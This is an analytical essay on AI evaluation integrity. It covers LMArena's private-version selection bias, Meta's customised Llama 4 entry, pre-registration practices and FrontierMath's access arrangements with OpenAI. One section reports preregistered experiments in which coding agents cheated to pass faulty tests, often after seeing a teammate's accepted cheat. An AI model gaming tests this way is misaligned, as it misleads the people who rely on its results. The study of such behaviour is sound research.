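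In one of these tests, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since two identical copies will differ by about 12 points on average when each rating has a standard error of 11 points. But a developer who could choose the higher rating would still have gained four places from noise.

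The researchers also entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The difference in scores is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real preference for the second version as well as luck.

### When the versions are not independent or equal

The table overstates the effect of luck if the versions' errors are correlated. For example, users might happen to ask many questions that suit the whole Llama family, which would raise all its ratings together. The published rating would include this shared increase, but a developer with a single version would get it too, so it adds nothing to the gain from choosing the best of several. If the errors have correlation ρ, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 27 versions gains 1.41s instead of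 2.00s.

New votes after release also reduce the effect, because the developer didn't use them to choose the model. If a model has an 11-point lead due to luck in 3,000 private votes, about three-fifths of that lead, or 7 points, will remain after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 point will remain after 27,000. Discarding the private votes would remove the lucky lead immediately, but the margin of error would be wider until enough new votes came in.

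LMArena relies on this argument when it replies that selection bias "quickly goes to zero". This is true for a popular model that stays on the site, but launch announcements may quote a model's first-day rating.

The versions may also differ in quality. If their true ratings have standard deviation t, the highest-scoring version's expected lead over the average is the multiple in the table times √(s² + t²), and a share t²/(s² + t²) of that lead is real. With ten versions, an s of 5 and a t of 10, the expected lead is about 17 points, of which about 14 are real and 3 are luck.

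### The case for private testing

The main dispute about Singh and colleagues' simulation is how much of the simulated gain comes from real differences between versions rather than luck. They simulated models with an average rating of 1,200 and found that the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher. (A summary in the same paper still gives an older figure of about 100 points from ten versions.) In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena team objects that the researchers drew ratings from a bell curve whose width they had chosen, and so mixed real differences with luck. The revised paper instead describes simulated votes and Bradley–Terry ratings, but a 50-point gain from 20 versions still implies a spread of about 27 points. That is more than five times the noise LMArena found, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between versions.

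LMArena sees such gains as a benefit of the site. Its operators write that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model" and that developers get early feedback from real users. According to The Decoder, they also called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

This argument is good for people who only want to choose a model, but weaker for those who want to compare developers or training methods. Singh and colleagues also simulated two model families. The weaker family ranked higher because its developer could pick the best of several versions, while the other developer could submit only one.

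LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It also says it tested nine pre-release models for Cohere from January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But developers could submit multiple versions only if they knew this was allowed, and the published policy didn't mention it. Cohere had run no private tests before the study.

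### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

A higher rating on the Arena can also reflect how well a model suits voters' preferences more than its general quality. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417, enough for second place. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison at first assumed the rating belonged to the released model, then noticed that Meta's announcement credited it to an "experimental chat version".

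The site's operators published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. The Decoder reports that the version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They then tested the released version, which placed 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

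Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Chatbot Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta responded that it experiments with many versions.

A difference of 30 places is probably too large to be explained by chance in the voting. The experimental version wrote in a different style, which voters seem to have liked. Meta published no ratings for its other private versions, so outsiders can't tell how much it gained by choosing among them.

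### Private trials as a source of training data

Private trials can also help developers prepare for the test, because a developer that runs its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues' share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one model to 19.4% with three. They estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

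LMArena objected to a separate figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. LMArena counted 40.9% for the two kinds together, close to the 38.6% total from the paper's figures.

Part of the imbalance arose because the site showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, while those from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in at most 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

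To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of that data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another language model as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
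| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain did not carry over to MMLU. LMArena fairly objects that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an automated judge rather than the Arena itself, so it doesn't show how much a model's rating there would rise. But the researchers found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They don't show that any company trained on such prompts to raise its rating.

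*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that Chatbot Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the ratings of those that remain. In a simulation with four models and a gradually changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

### The rules in late 2026

Willison reports that LMArena first replied to the paper by saying it already prevented developers from simply reporting their highest score, because it published only the score of the model they released. Willison was disappointed because this missed the paper's point that a developer who has seen every score can release the version that did best.

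The site has since changed several rules, but not that one. The table compares the researchers' five recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all private results permanently | Developers get the results of private tests privately |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no published cap |
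| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list of retired models |

Arena also reweights the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the ratings, but this doesn't make the shares of data more equal.

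The main change aimed at selection is a label for ratings that don't yet have enough fresh votes. In 2025, LMArena promised to mark a rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025. The label covers every model first tested under a codename, even if the developer tested only one, but the policy now requires "enough" fresh votes without giving a number. Arena can also discard early votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though the changelog gives no reason.

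A developer that launches a model on the site before its general release must now confirm in writing that this version is identical to the one it releases, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules would have applied directly to Llama 4 if Meta had launched it that way. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, but they can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun, so they can't hide a bad result by quitting early.

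Outsiders may have less data for checking the ratings than LMArena once promised. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. In its current policy, it promises to share only "portions of our data".

Arena's funding has also changed. In 2024, LMSYS accepted only unconditional gifts. In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to businesses, including the AI developers whose models it ranks. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that by October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion and its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and there is no evidence that customers have bought better ratings. But developers may be less willing to pay for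 private evaluations if the results are made public.

### What a public register would have shown

If Chatbot Arena had kept a public register of every trial, with the developer's name, the exact version and the final rating, readers could have seen all 27 of Meta's versions when Llama 4 came out. They need the losing versions' scores to correct the winner's rating for luck. Suppose ten versions average 1,300 with a standard deviation of 11, and the best scores 1,320. If each rating has a standard error of 5, luck accounts for about a fifth of the variance, so the best estimate of the winner's true rating is about 1,316.

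The register would also have made it easier to notice that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. For models that run only on their developers' computers, readers would still have to trust the developers that the tested and released versions were the same.

The operators rejected the idea of publishing these scores, saying it "makes no sense to show scores for pre-release models", according to TechCrunch. Early publication could indeed reveal a company's plans, and naming the developer during a test could influence voters. A register could avoid both problems by keeping entries sealed until the developer releases a model from the same family, or until a fixed period passes.

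Even a complete register would not have stopped Meta from tuning a model to please voters, or given smaller developers more prompts. It also would not record trials run outside Arena. A developer can train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, on past Arena votes and use it to compare any number of draft models on its own computers. Arena now offers this kind of ranking itself. Its *Product Changelog* records the July 2026 launch of AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences.

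## Pre-registration in medicine, psychology and AI evaluation

A public register of Chatbot Arena's private trials would list the versions tested and their ratings. In a full pre-registration, before researchers see any results, they also write down what they expect, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can then tell a planned test from one the researchers thought of afterwards.

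### What a full pre-registration contains

Suppose a team believes that training on human games makes a Hanabi agent a better partner. It plans to compare an agent trained on those games with one trained without them. A full pre-registration would have eight parts.

| Item | Example | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training on human games raises the average score with human proxies | Inventing an explanation to fit the result |
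| System version | The exact code and weights of both agents | Swapping in a better agent |
| Sample size | 1,000 games for each agent | Treating a very small test as conclusive |
| Main outcome | Mean score in two-player games | Reporting whichever measure looks best |
| Analysis | The difference between the means, with a 95% confidence interval | Trying several analyses and reporting one |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 1,000 games, whatever the score | Stopping while ahead |
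| Time stamp | A date from an outside registry, before the first game | Writing the plan after seeing the results |
| Record of deviations | A dated list of changes, with reasons | Changing the plan without telling readers |

Fixing the main outcome and the stopping rule in advance limits the risk of false findings. Suppose the human games make no difference, and the team counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If the team measures ten unrelated outcomes, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of finding at least one significant result. If it measures one outcome but checks after each 20% of the games, and stops as soon as the result is significant, its chance of a false finding is about 14% instead of 5%.

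Researchers usually pre-register a plan by filing it in a time-stamped repository. Nobody has to approve the plan, and they can keep it hidden until they are ready to publish. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers examine the plan and the journal accepts the paper before any results exist, so it can't reject the paper for a disappointing result. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the format to a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s, which is earlier than many psychologists realise.

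Signing up for a benchmark run can involve much less than either. An entrant might get access by giving the host a name and a short description of an agent, without predicting anything or committing to an analysis.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

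None of the earlier trials were registered before publication. All the later ones were, on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers had to name their main outcome. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present one of those as the main result, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked positive, almost the same share as before 2000.

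Trials were not randomly assigned to register, and registration in the data began around 2000, so anything else that changed around then could have contributed to the fall. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall. A loss of industry support doesn't explain it either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some. But approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer effective treatments to test.

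The choice of outcomes changed too. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an indirect main outcome, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This can't explain the whole fall, because even among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, the number finding a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so many must have registered with the trial already under way. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how much more effective a plan would be if researchers had to file it before treating the first patient.

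### Fewer positive results in psychology

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspicious on its own. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and psychologists often aim for 80%. If every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of the results would be positive. At the same power, 44% is what one would expect if about half the hypotheses were true:

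0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.44

The first term is the true effects that the studies detect, and the second is the false alarms.

However, researchers chose which format to use, so this comparison was not randomised either. They may prefer a registered report for a risky idea or for retesting a finding they doubt, and such studies would produce fewer positive results in either format. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible but unproven reason for the gap.

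*Preregistration in practice* summarises two further comparisons, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues. Both included some registered reports among the preregistered studies.

| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials (Kaplan and Irvin) | 8% | 57% |
| Registered reports and ordinary papers (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
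| Preregistered and other psychology papers (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| Preregistered and other psychology studies (Toth and colleagues) | 48% | 66% |

Schäfer and Schwarz also found a median effect size of 0.16 in the preregistered papers and 0.36 in the others. But *Preregistration in practice* did not find fewer positive results in preregistered studies than in others. The evidence is therefore stronger for registered reports than for pre-registration alone. That makes sense, because only registered reports guarantee that someone has reviewed the plan and that a null result will be published.

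### Plans that researchers did not follow

Preregistration does little good if nobody compares the plan with the finished paper. *Absolutely Maybe*, a blog hosted by PLOS, describes Claesen and colleagues' check of preregistered studies. In 14 studies, more than half of those checked, the researchers reported analyses they had not preregistered, and only 3 of the 14 papers disclosed this. Five papers left out the results of some preregistered analyses, and two of those five disclosed or explained the omission.

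Some of the deviations were trivial or debatable, but others were the kind that pre-registration is supposed to prevent. In 11 papers, a reader who trusted the word "preregistered" would have mistaken unplanned analyses for planned ones.

A benchmark host can catch some deviations more easily than a journal can, because it knows how many games an entrant played and what the scores were. If the program runs on the host's machines, the host also knows which version played.

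### Workshops for papers without results

Machine-learning researchers first tried registered reports on a small scale, at a computer-vision conference. In *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) asked for papers with "writing only, no experiments" by 20 July. Authors then had from 10 August to 26 October to run the experiments.

Larger workshops followed at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) argue that the field puts too much weight on beating the best benchmark score. They say researchers leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures. At the workshop, authors had to submit a paper that justified an idea from theory or earlier work and described the experiments they would run. Reviewers had no scores to compare, so they judged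 the argument and the design.

The organisers' guide for 2021, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, limited proposals to five pages and excluded confirmatory experiments. The organisers accepted ten proposals and gave authors until May 2022 to submit their results. Reviewers would then check that the authors had made "a good-faith attempt" to complete the experiments. This test is looser than comparing each analysis with the plan, and Claesen and colleagues' findings suggest that it will miss some deviations from it.

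The organisers learned there was demand for the format. The 2020 proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues call that first round successful and mention requests to repeat it. Finding out whether the format made the results more reliable would require comparing these papers with similar ones from ordinary workshops.

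*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) adapts the idea to everyday model building. It offers a short template for researchers who train predictive models and reports a qualitative study of machine-learning researchers. In a blog post, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, one of its authors calls pre-registration "no silver bullet" but is cautiously optimistic about it.

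### PREP-Eval's six phases

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase procedure for evaluating AI systems, intended particularly for small and medium-sized teams. The team registers its plan at the end of the third phase.

One of their six use cases is a hypothetical choice between two face-recognition systems, which they work through up to phase 3. The last column of the table gives an invented version that covers all six phases, in which an office wants to use face recognition to unlock its doors.

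| Phase | What the team does | The office doors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the measure of success and the available resources | Choose the system that admits fewer strangers, as long as it rejects no more than 2% of staff |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compares possible methods, chooses one with reasons and specifies the analysis | Test both systems on the same 2,000 photos of staff and 2,000 of strangers, then compare their error rates |
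| 3. Project plan | Sets a timetable, asks for comments and registers the plan | File the plan before running either system |
| 4. Data collection | Runs a pilot and then the full test, and checks the data | The pilot shows that the night camera blurs faces, so the team retakes those photos and records the change |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and measures the uncertainty | Compare the error rates as planned, and report separately that one system struggles with hats |
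| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions, decides what to do next and explains every deviation | Buy the better system, and file the results beside the original plan |

The procedure separates the purpose of an evaluation from what it measures. A team that started with a measure might have picked overall accuracy, which treats admitting a stranger and turning away an employee as equally bad. Starting with the purpose shows that the office needs two error rates.

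The protection is weakest in phase 5, when the team looks through the data before the main analysis and may adjust the analysis plan if it finds unexpected patterns. Pre-registration is meant to expose such changes, so readers depend on the team to list them honestly in phase 6. The team may also keep its registration private, so that outsiders cannot count the evaluations that never produced a report.

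A dishonest team could run the evaluation and then register it as if it were a plan. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this because commenters may ask for changes. If a reviewer or auditor insists on even a small change, the finished results will no longer match the plan.

It is too early to say how much the procedure improves evaluations. Five of the six use cases apply it to studies other researchers had already published, and the sixth is hypothetical. The argument for it relies mainly on what registration seems to have done in other fields.

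### Seventeen preregistered experiments on cheating

Some AI researchers already preregister their experiments in detail. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether cheating spreads among coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

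Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol in the project's repository. It fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code. It also gave a prediction interval for each hypothesis, a range in which the result should fall. Vaid chose the sample sizes using simulations based on earlier results, and most experiments used 84 agents per condition, with six attempts at each of 14 problems. Configuration files fixed the version and settings of the OpenAI models. If the protocol changed during an experiment, Vaid added the date and the reason.

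As described, this covers almost everything in a full pre-registration. Readers can't check it yet, because Vaid will release the protocols only with the published article. A repository that the researcher controls is also weaker evidence of a date than a copy held by an outside registry.

Vaid reports deciding to pool the experiments only after running them, but fixed the pooling method before the first pooled analysis. The pooled estimate compares agents that saw an accepted cheat with agents that worked alone or had an empty record. The odds of cheating were 119 times higher in the first group by one method and 63 times higher by another. The effect is clear with both methods, but its reported size depends heavily on which one is used. Vaid therefore treats the preregistered tests within each experiment as the confirmatory results.

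### Exploration, changing models and paperwork

Carro and colleagues argue that researchers who pre-register may still explore as much as they like, provided they say which analyses they planned. This is their reply to the common objection that a fixed plan prevents discovery. Registering a series of small experiments also lets researchers learn from each one before the next. In Vaid's first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were really cheats. Vaid revised the detector, and in the next six experiments the figure was at least 99.4%.

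Some evidence suggests that planning doesn't make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the two groups about equally novel and creative, and the registered reports much higher for rigour. These are opinions about published papers, so they don't show whether the format discourages some researchers from pursuing unusual ideas.

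A developer may replace an AI model before anyone has finished testing it, a problem that heart researchers mostly don't face. Evaluators can deal with this by naming a rule in their plan instead of a version, such as "the newest model available on the day testing starts". Carro and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which tests the team will use to track progress during development and which it will save for the final model. They accept that their procedure is a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods.

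They also accept that pre-registration takes more documentation than writing a report at the end. But they argue that the team has to make most of these decisions anyway, and that making them early can reveal that a test is too small before anyone pays for it. They add that the UK AI Security Institute reports using pre-registration to speed up its evaluations.

Vague plans are harder to deal with, because a plan to "evaluate coordination with human-like partners" would fit almost any result. Registering the analysis code, as Vaid did, leaves much less room for interpretation, and the reviewers of a registered report can send a vague plan back.

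A preregistered analysis can still be wrong. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes. In an earlier draft, they divided the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups by the gap between two repeated runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is wider on average than the gap between two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even with no disparity. Preregistering this analysis would not have corrected the error.

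### How AH2AC2 compares with the full list

AH2AC2 entrants register a planned experiment before their official games. Neither the paper nor the documentation includes the questions on the registration form, so the form may cover more than the table shows.

| Item | Covered? | What the paper and documentation establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Unclear | Entrants register a "planned experiment", with no mention of a prediction |
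| System version | Unclear | The organisers want to understand the entrant's approach, but don't mention identifying a finished agent |
| Sample size | Yes | The organisers set the number of games |
| Main outcome | Mostly | The leaderboard gives the mean and median scores, without naming either as the main one |
| Analysis | Partly | Every agent gets the same summary scores, but there is no stated rule for comparing agents |
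| Stopping rule | Mostly | A run ends after a set number of games, but the treatment of unfinished runs is unclear |
| Time stamp | Partly | Registration comes before the official games, but the organisers don't mention a public date |
| Record of deviations | Unclear | The documented procedure has no such step |

AH2AC2 best covers the items that the host decides for everyone. An entrant can't choose a convenient sample size or invent a new measure, regardless of what is on the form.

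Naming a main outcome would still help. In the two-player baseline results from Dizdarević and colleagues, fictitious co-play has a slightly higher mean than Other-Play (14.01 against 13.91) but a lower median (16 against 19), so the developer of either method could claim the better result by choosing which statistic to report.

In most machine-learning research, anyone can run an experiment on a public dataset and write the plan afterwards. AH2AC2 prevents this for first entries, because entrants can't play the official partners until the organisers have approved their registration. An entrant planning a later entry has already seen how the partners play.

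AH2AC2's organisers could establish which version of an agent was entered with little effort by having entrants register a hash of it, a short code calculated from the agent's files that changes if anyone alters them. Morla and colleagues publish a commitment with a similar purpose, which lets outsiders audit their hidden test cases without seeing them. If a score looked doubtful, the organisers could ask for the files, check them against the hash and see whether that agent makes the recorded moves. For agents that choose moves at random, the entrant would also have to register the random seed.

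## FrontierMath and other private tests: who holds the questions

A registered plan shows what an entrant intended to test, but not whether the entrant had already seen the questions. With a private test, outsiders depend on the host to tell them who has access. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of the solutions, although many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems.

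### The terms of access

More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check and that a guess had less than a 1% chance of matching (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). At launch, no model solved more than 2% of the problems.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this was the first public mention of the connection. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems, and many didn't know who was paying.

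Epoch AI set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, after contributors and researchers raised concerns. The document states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to all the questions, and to all the solutions except those for 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

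Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell all contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some.

Even the 50 problems are only partly held out. OpenAI has the questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them or to write similar ones for practice, though there is no evidence that it did. Epoch protected part of Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems, more strongly by keeping both the questions and the solutions to itself. The table, based on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, shows the arrangements in early 2026.

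| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026, leaving 338 problems, 12 of them public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the 338, which Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes only as "a subset".

### What a developer can gain without training on the problems

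Tamay Besiroglu, replying for Epoch on LessWrong, called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it has tested the model on held-out problems. Epoch was still preparing those problems, so it could not have used them to check the announced score.

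Some critics wanted the agreement in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted by Meyer (2025) in *Fortune*, wanted OpenAI to explain how it had used the data, including any "data augmentation", which can mean making new training examples from existing ones.

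A promise not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. A developer that holds the problems and answers can score hundreds of experimental models on them, with no limit on runs, which allows adaptive overfitting. A company that depends on Epoch for testing may get only one score for each finished model, which is much less useful during development. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, raises the possibility that OpenAI used the material to check a program that grades a model's reasoning step by step.

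Others in these discussions doubted that the advantage was large, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write its own problems. That is a fair reply to the complaint about competition, but not to the complaint about consent. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to warn the public about dangerous capabilities, and might have refused to help a developer measure its progress towards them.

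### Comparing exposed and held-out problems

If having the solutions raised OpenAI's scores, its models should do worse on problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Epoch reported this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the results are consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage on the exposed problems to a 25-point advantage. To detect a real gap of 5 points, Epoch would need roughly 800 problems in each group, more than twice as many as the whole benchmark contains.

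In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the held-out problems than on the rest, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar earlier result for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never been given. These numbers are small, and the held-out problems may be easier. Epoch could check whether they are by scoring other companies' models on both groups of problems, since those companies had access to neither.

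Another weakness of the comparison for Tiers 1–3 is that OpenAI has the questions for both groups. Any benefit it got from the questions alone would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

The host of a private test has to find nearly all of its mistakes, because outsiders can't check the questions as they can with a public test. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviewers had found errors in about 5% of a random sample of FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

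Publishing questions doesn't guarantee that someone will find the errors quickly, though. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one of the ten public sample problems from Tiers 1–3 was also misstated until January 2026. The grader had marked several models wrong for correctly answering the problem as written. Epoch also found that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers that five versions of OpenAI's models gave to a Tier 4 problem. Tier 4 has 48 problems, so one such error changes a score by about two percentage points.

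The faulty problems could help Epoch look for leaks. A model is unlikely to reach a wrong official answer by chance, so matching several of them would suggest that the answer key had leaked. But a mathematician and a model could easily make some of the same mistakes independently, so Epoch would have to compare the matches on exposed problems with those on held-out ones.

Hosts can also look for questions on which every agent gives the same answer and is marked wrong. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) applies this method to an electrical engineering test in which a program checks each agent's solution. In one hidden case, three agents asked to locate a fault in a power network all chose the same section, and the program rejected it. The agents were right, and the program contained an error that the benchmark's own checks had missed because the reference solution relied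 on the same code.

Trashchenkov warns that this method works less well on harder tests, where genuine failures are common. At FrontierMath's launch, models failed almost every problem, so failure alone would have revealed little. Several models giving the same answer that was marked wrong would have been a better clue, because the problems were designed to make their answers nearly impossible to guess.

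### Payment and unequal access

A benchmark organiser that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the developer, or may agree to terms that favour it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators can face a conflict of interest when the developers they evaluate pay them or buy services from them. The paper adds that a group of outside evaluators has proposed minimum conditions for independence, covering access to models, payments that depend on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

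Epoch's defence is that tests of this kind are expensive and someone has to pay for them. One commenter on LessWrong roughly estimated from job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Outside funding doesn't have to give the funder control over what the evaluator publishes. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. It then reported a score of 2% on Tier 4, counting as failures most of the eight problems where the connection had broken down. One low score doesn't prove independence, but readers at least knew who had paid and on what terms.

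Unequal access is harder to defend. OpenAI could run FrontierMath itself as often as it liked, while its competitors had to go through Epoch. The hosts of the Hanabi challenge have a similar advantage over entrants, but they don't sell a competing product. OpenAI's scores are also hard to compare with Epoch's, because OpenAI ran o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, without Epoch's involvement, and may have used better tools around the model or more computing power.

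Epoch also has to prevent leaks to other developers during testing, the same problem that led ARC Prize to create its semi-private set. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, on another company's servers so that DeepSeek wouldn't receive the questions. Those servers failed so often that Epoch scored only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the result less precise.

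Epoch AI has since offered more equal terms on other projects. On its *FrontierMath* open problems page, it offers paid access to the programs that check solutions and promises to grant this access uniformly and never exclusively, although the fee still favours richer developers.

Epoch needs no secret answers for its newest benchmark. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

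Nobody can leak the answer to an unsolved conjecture, but this protection ends when someone publishes a solution. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures by late October 2026. Epoch lists the known solutions so that readers can compare their dates with the end of a model's training data. It also allows each model only one official attempt per problem. Because the conjectures are public, every developer can still work on them before the test.

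### Checking a test without publishing it

A host can publish hashes of a hidden test's questions to prove that it hasn't changed them. For AgentFairBench, their test for bias in AI agents, Morla and colleagues publish a hash of every hidden item and another of the whole file, along with the number of items, their difficulty and the rules for writing them.

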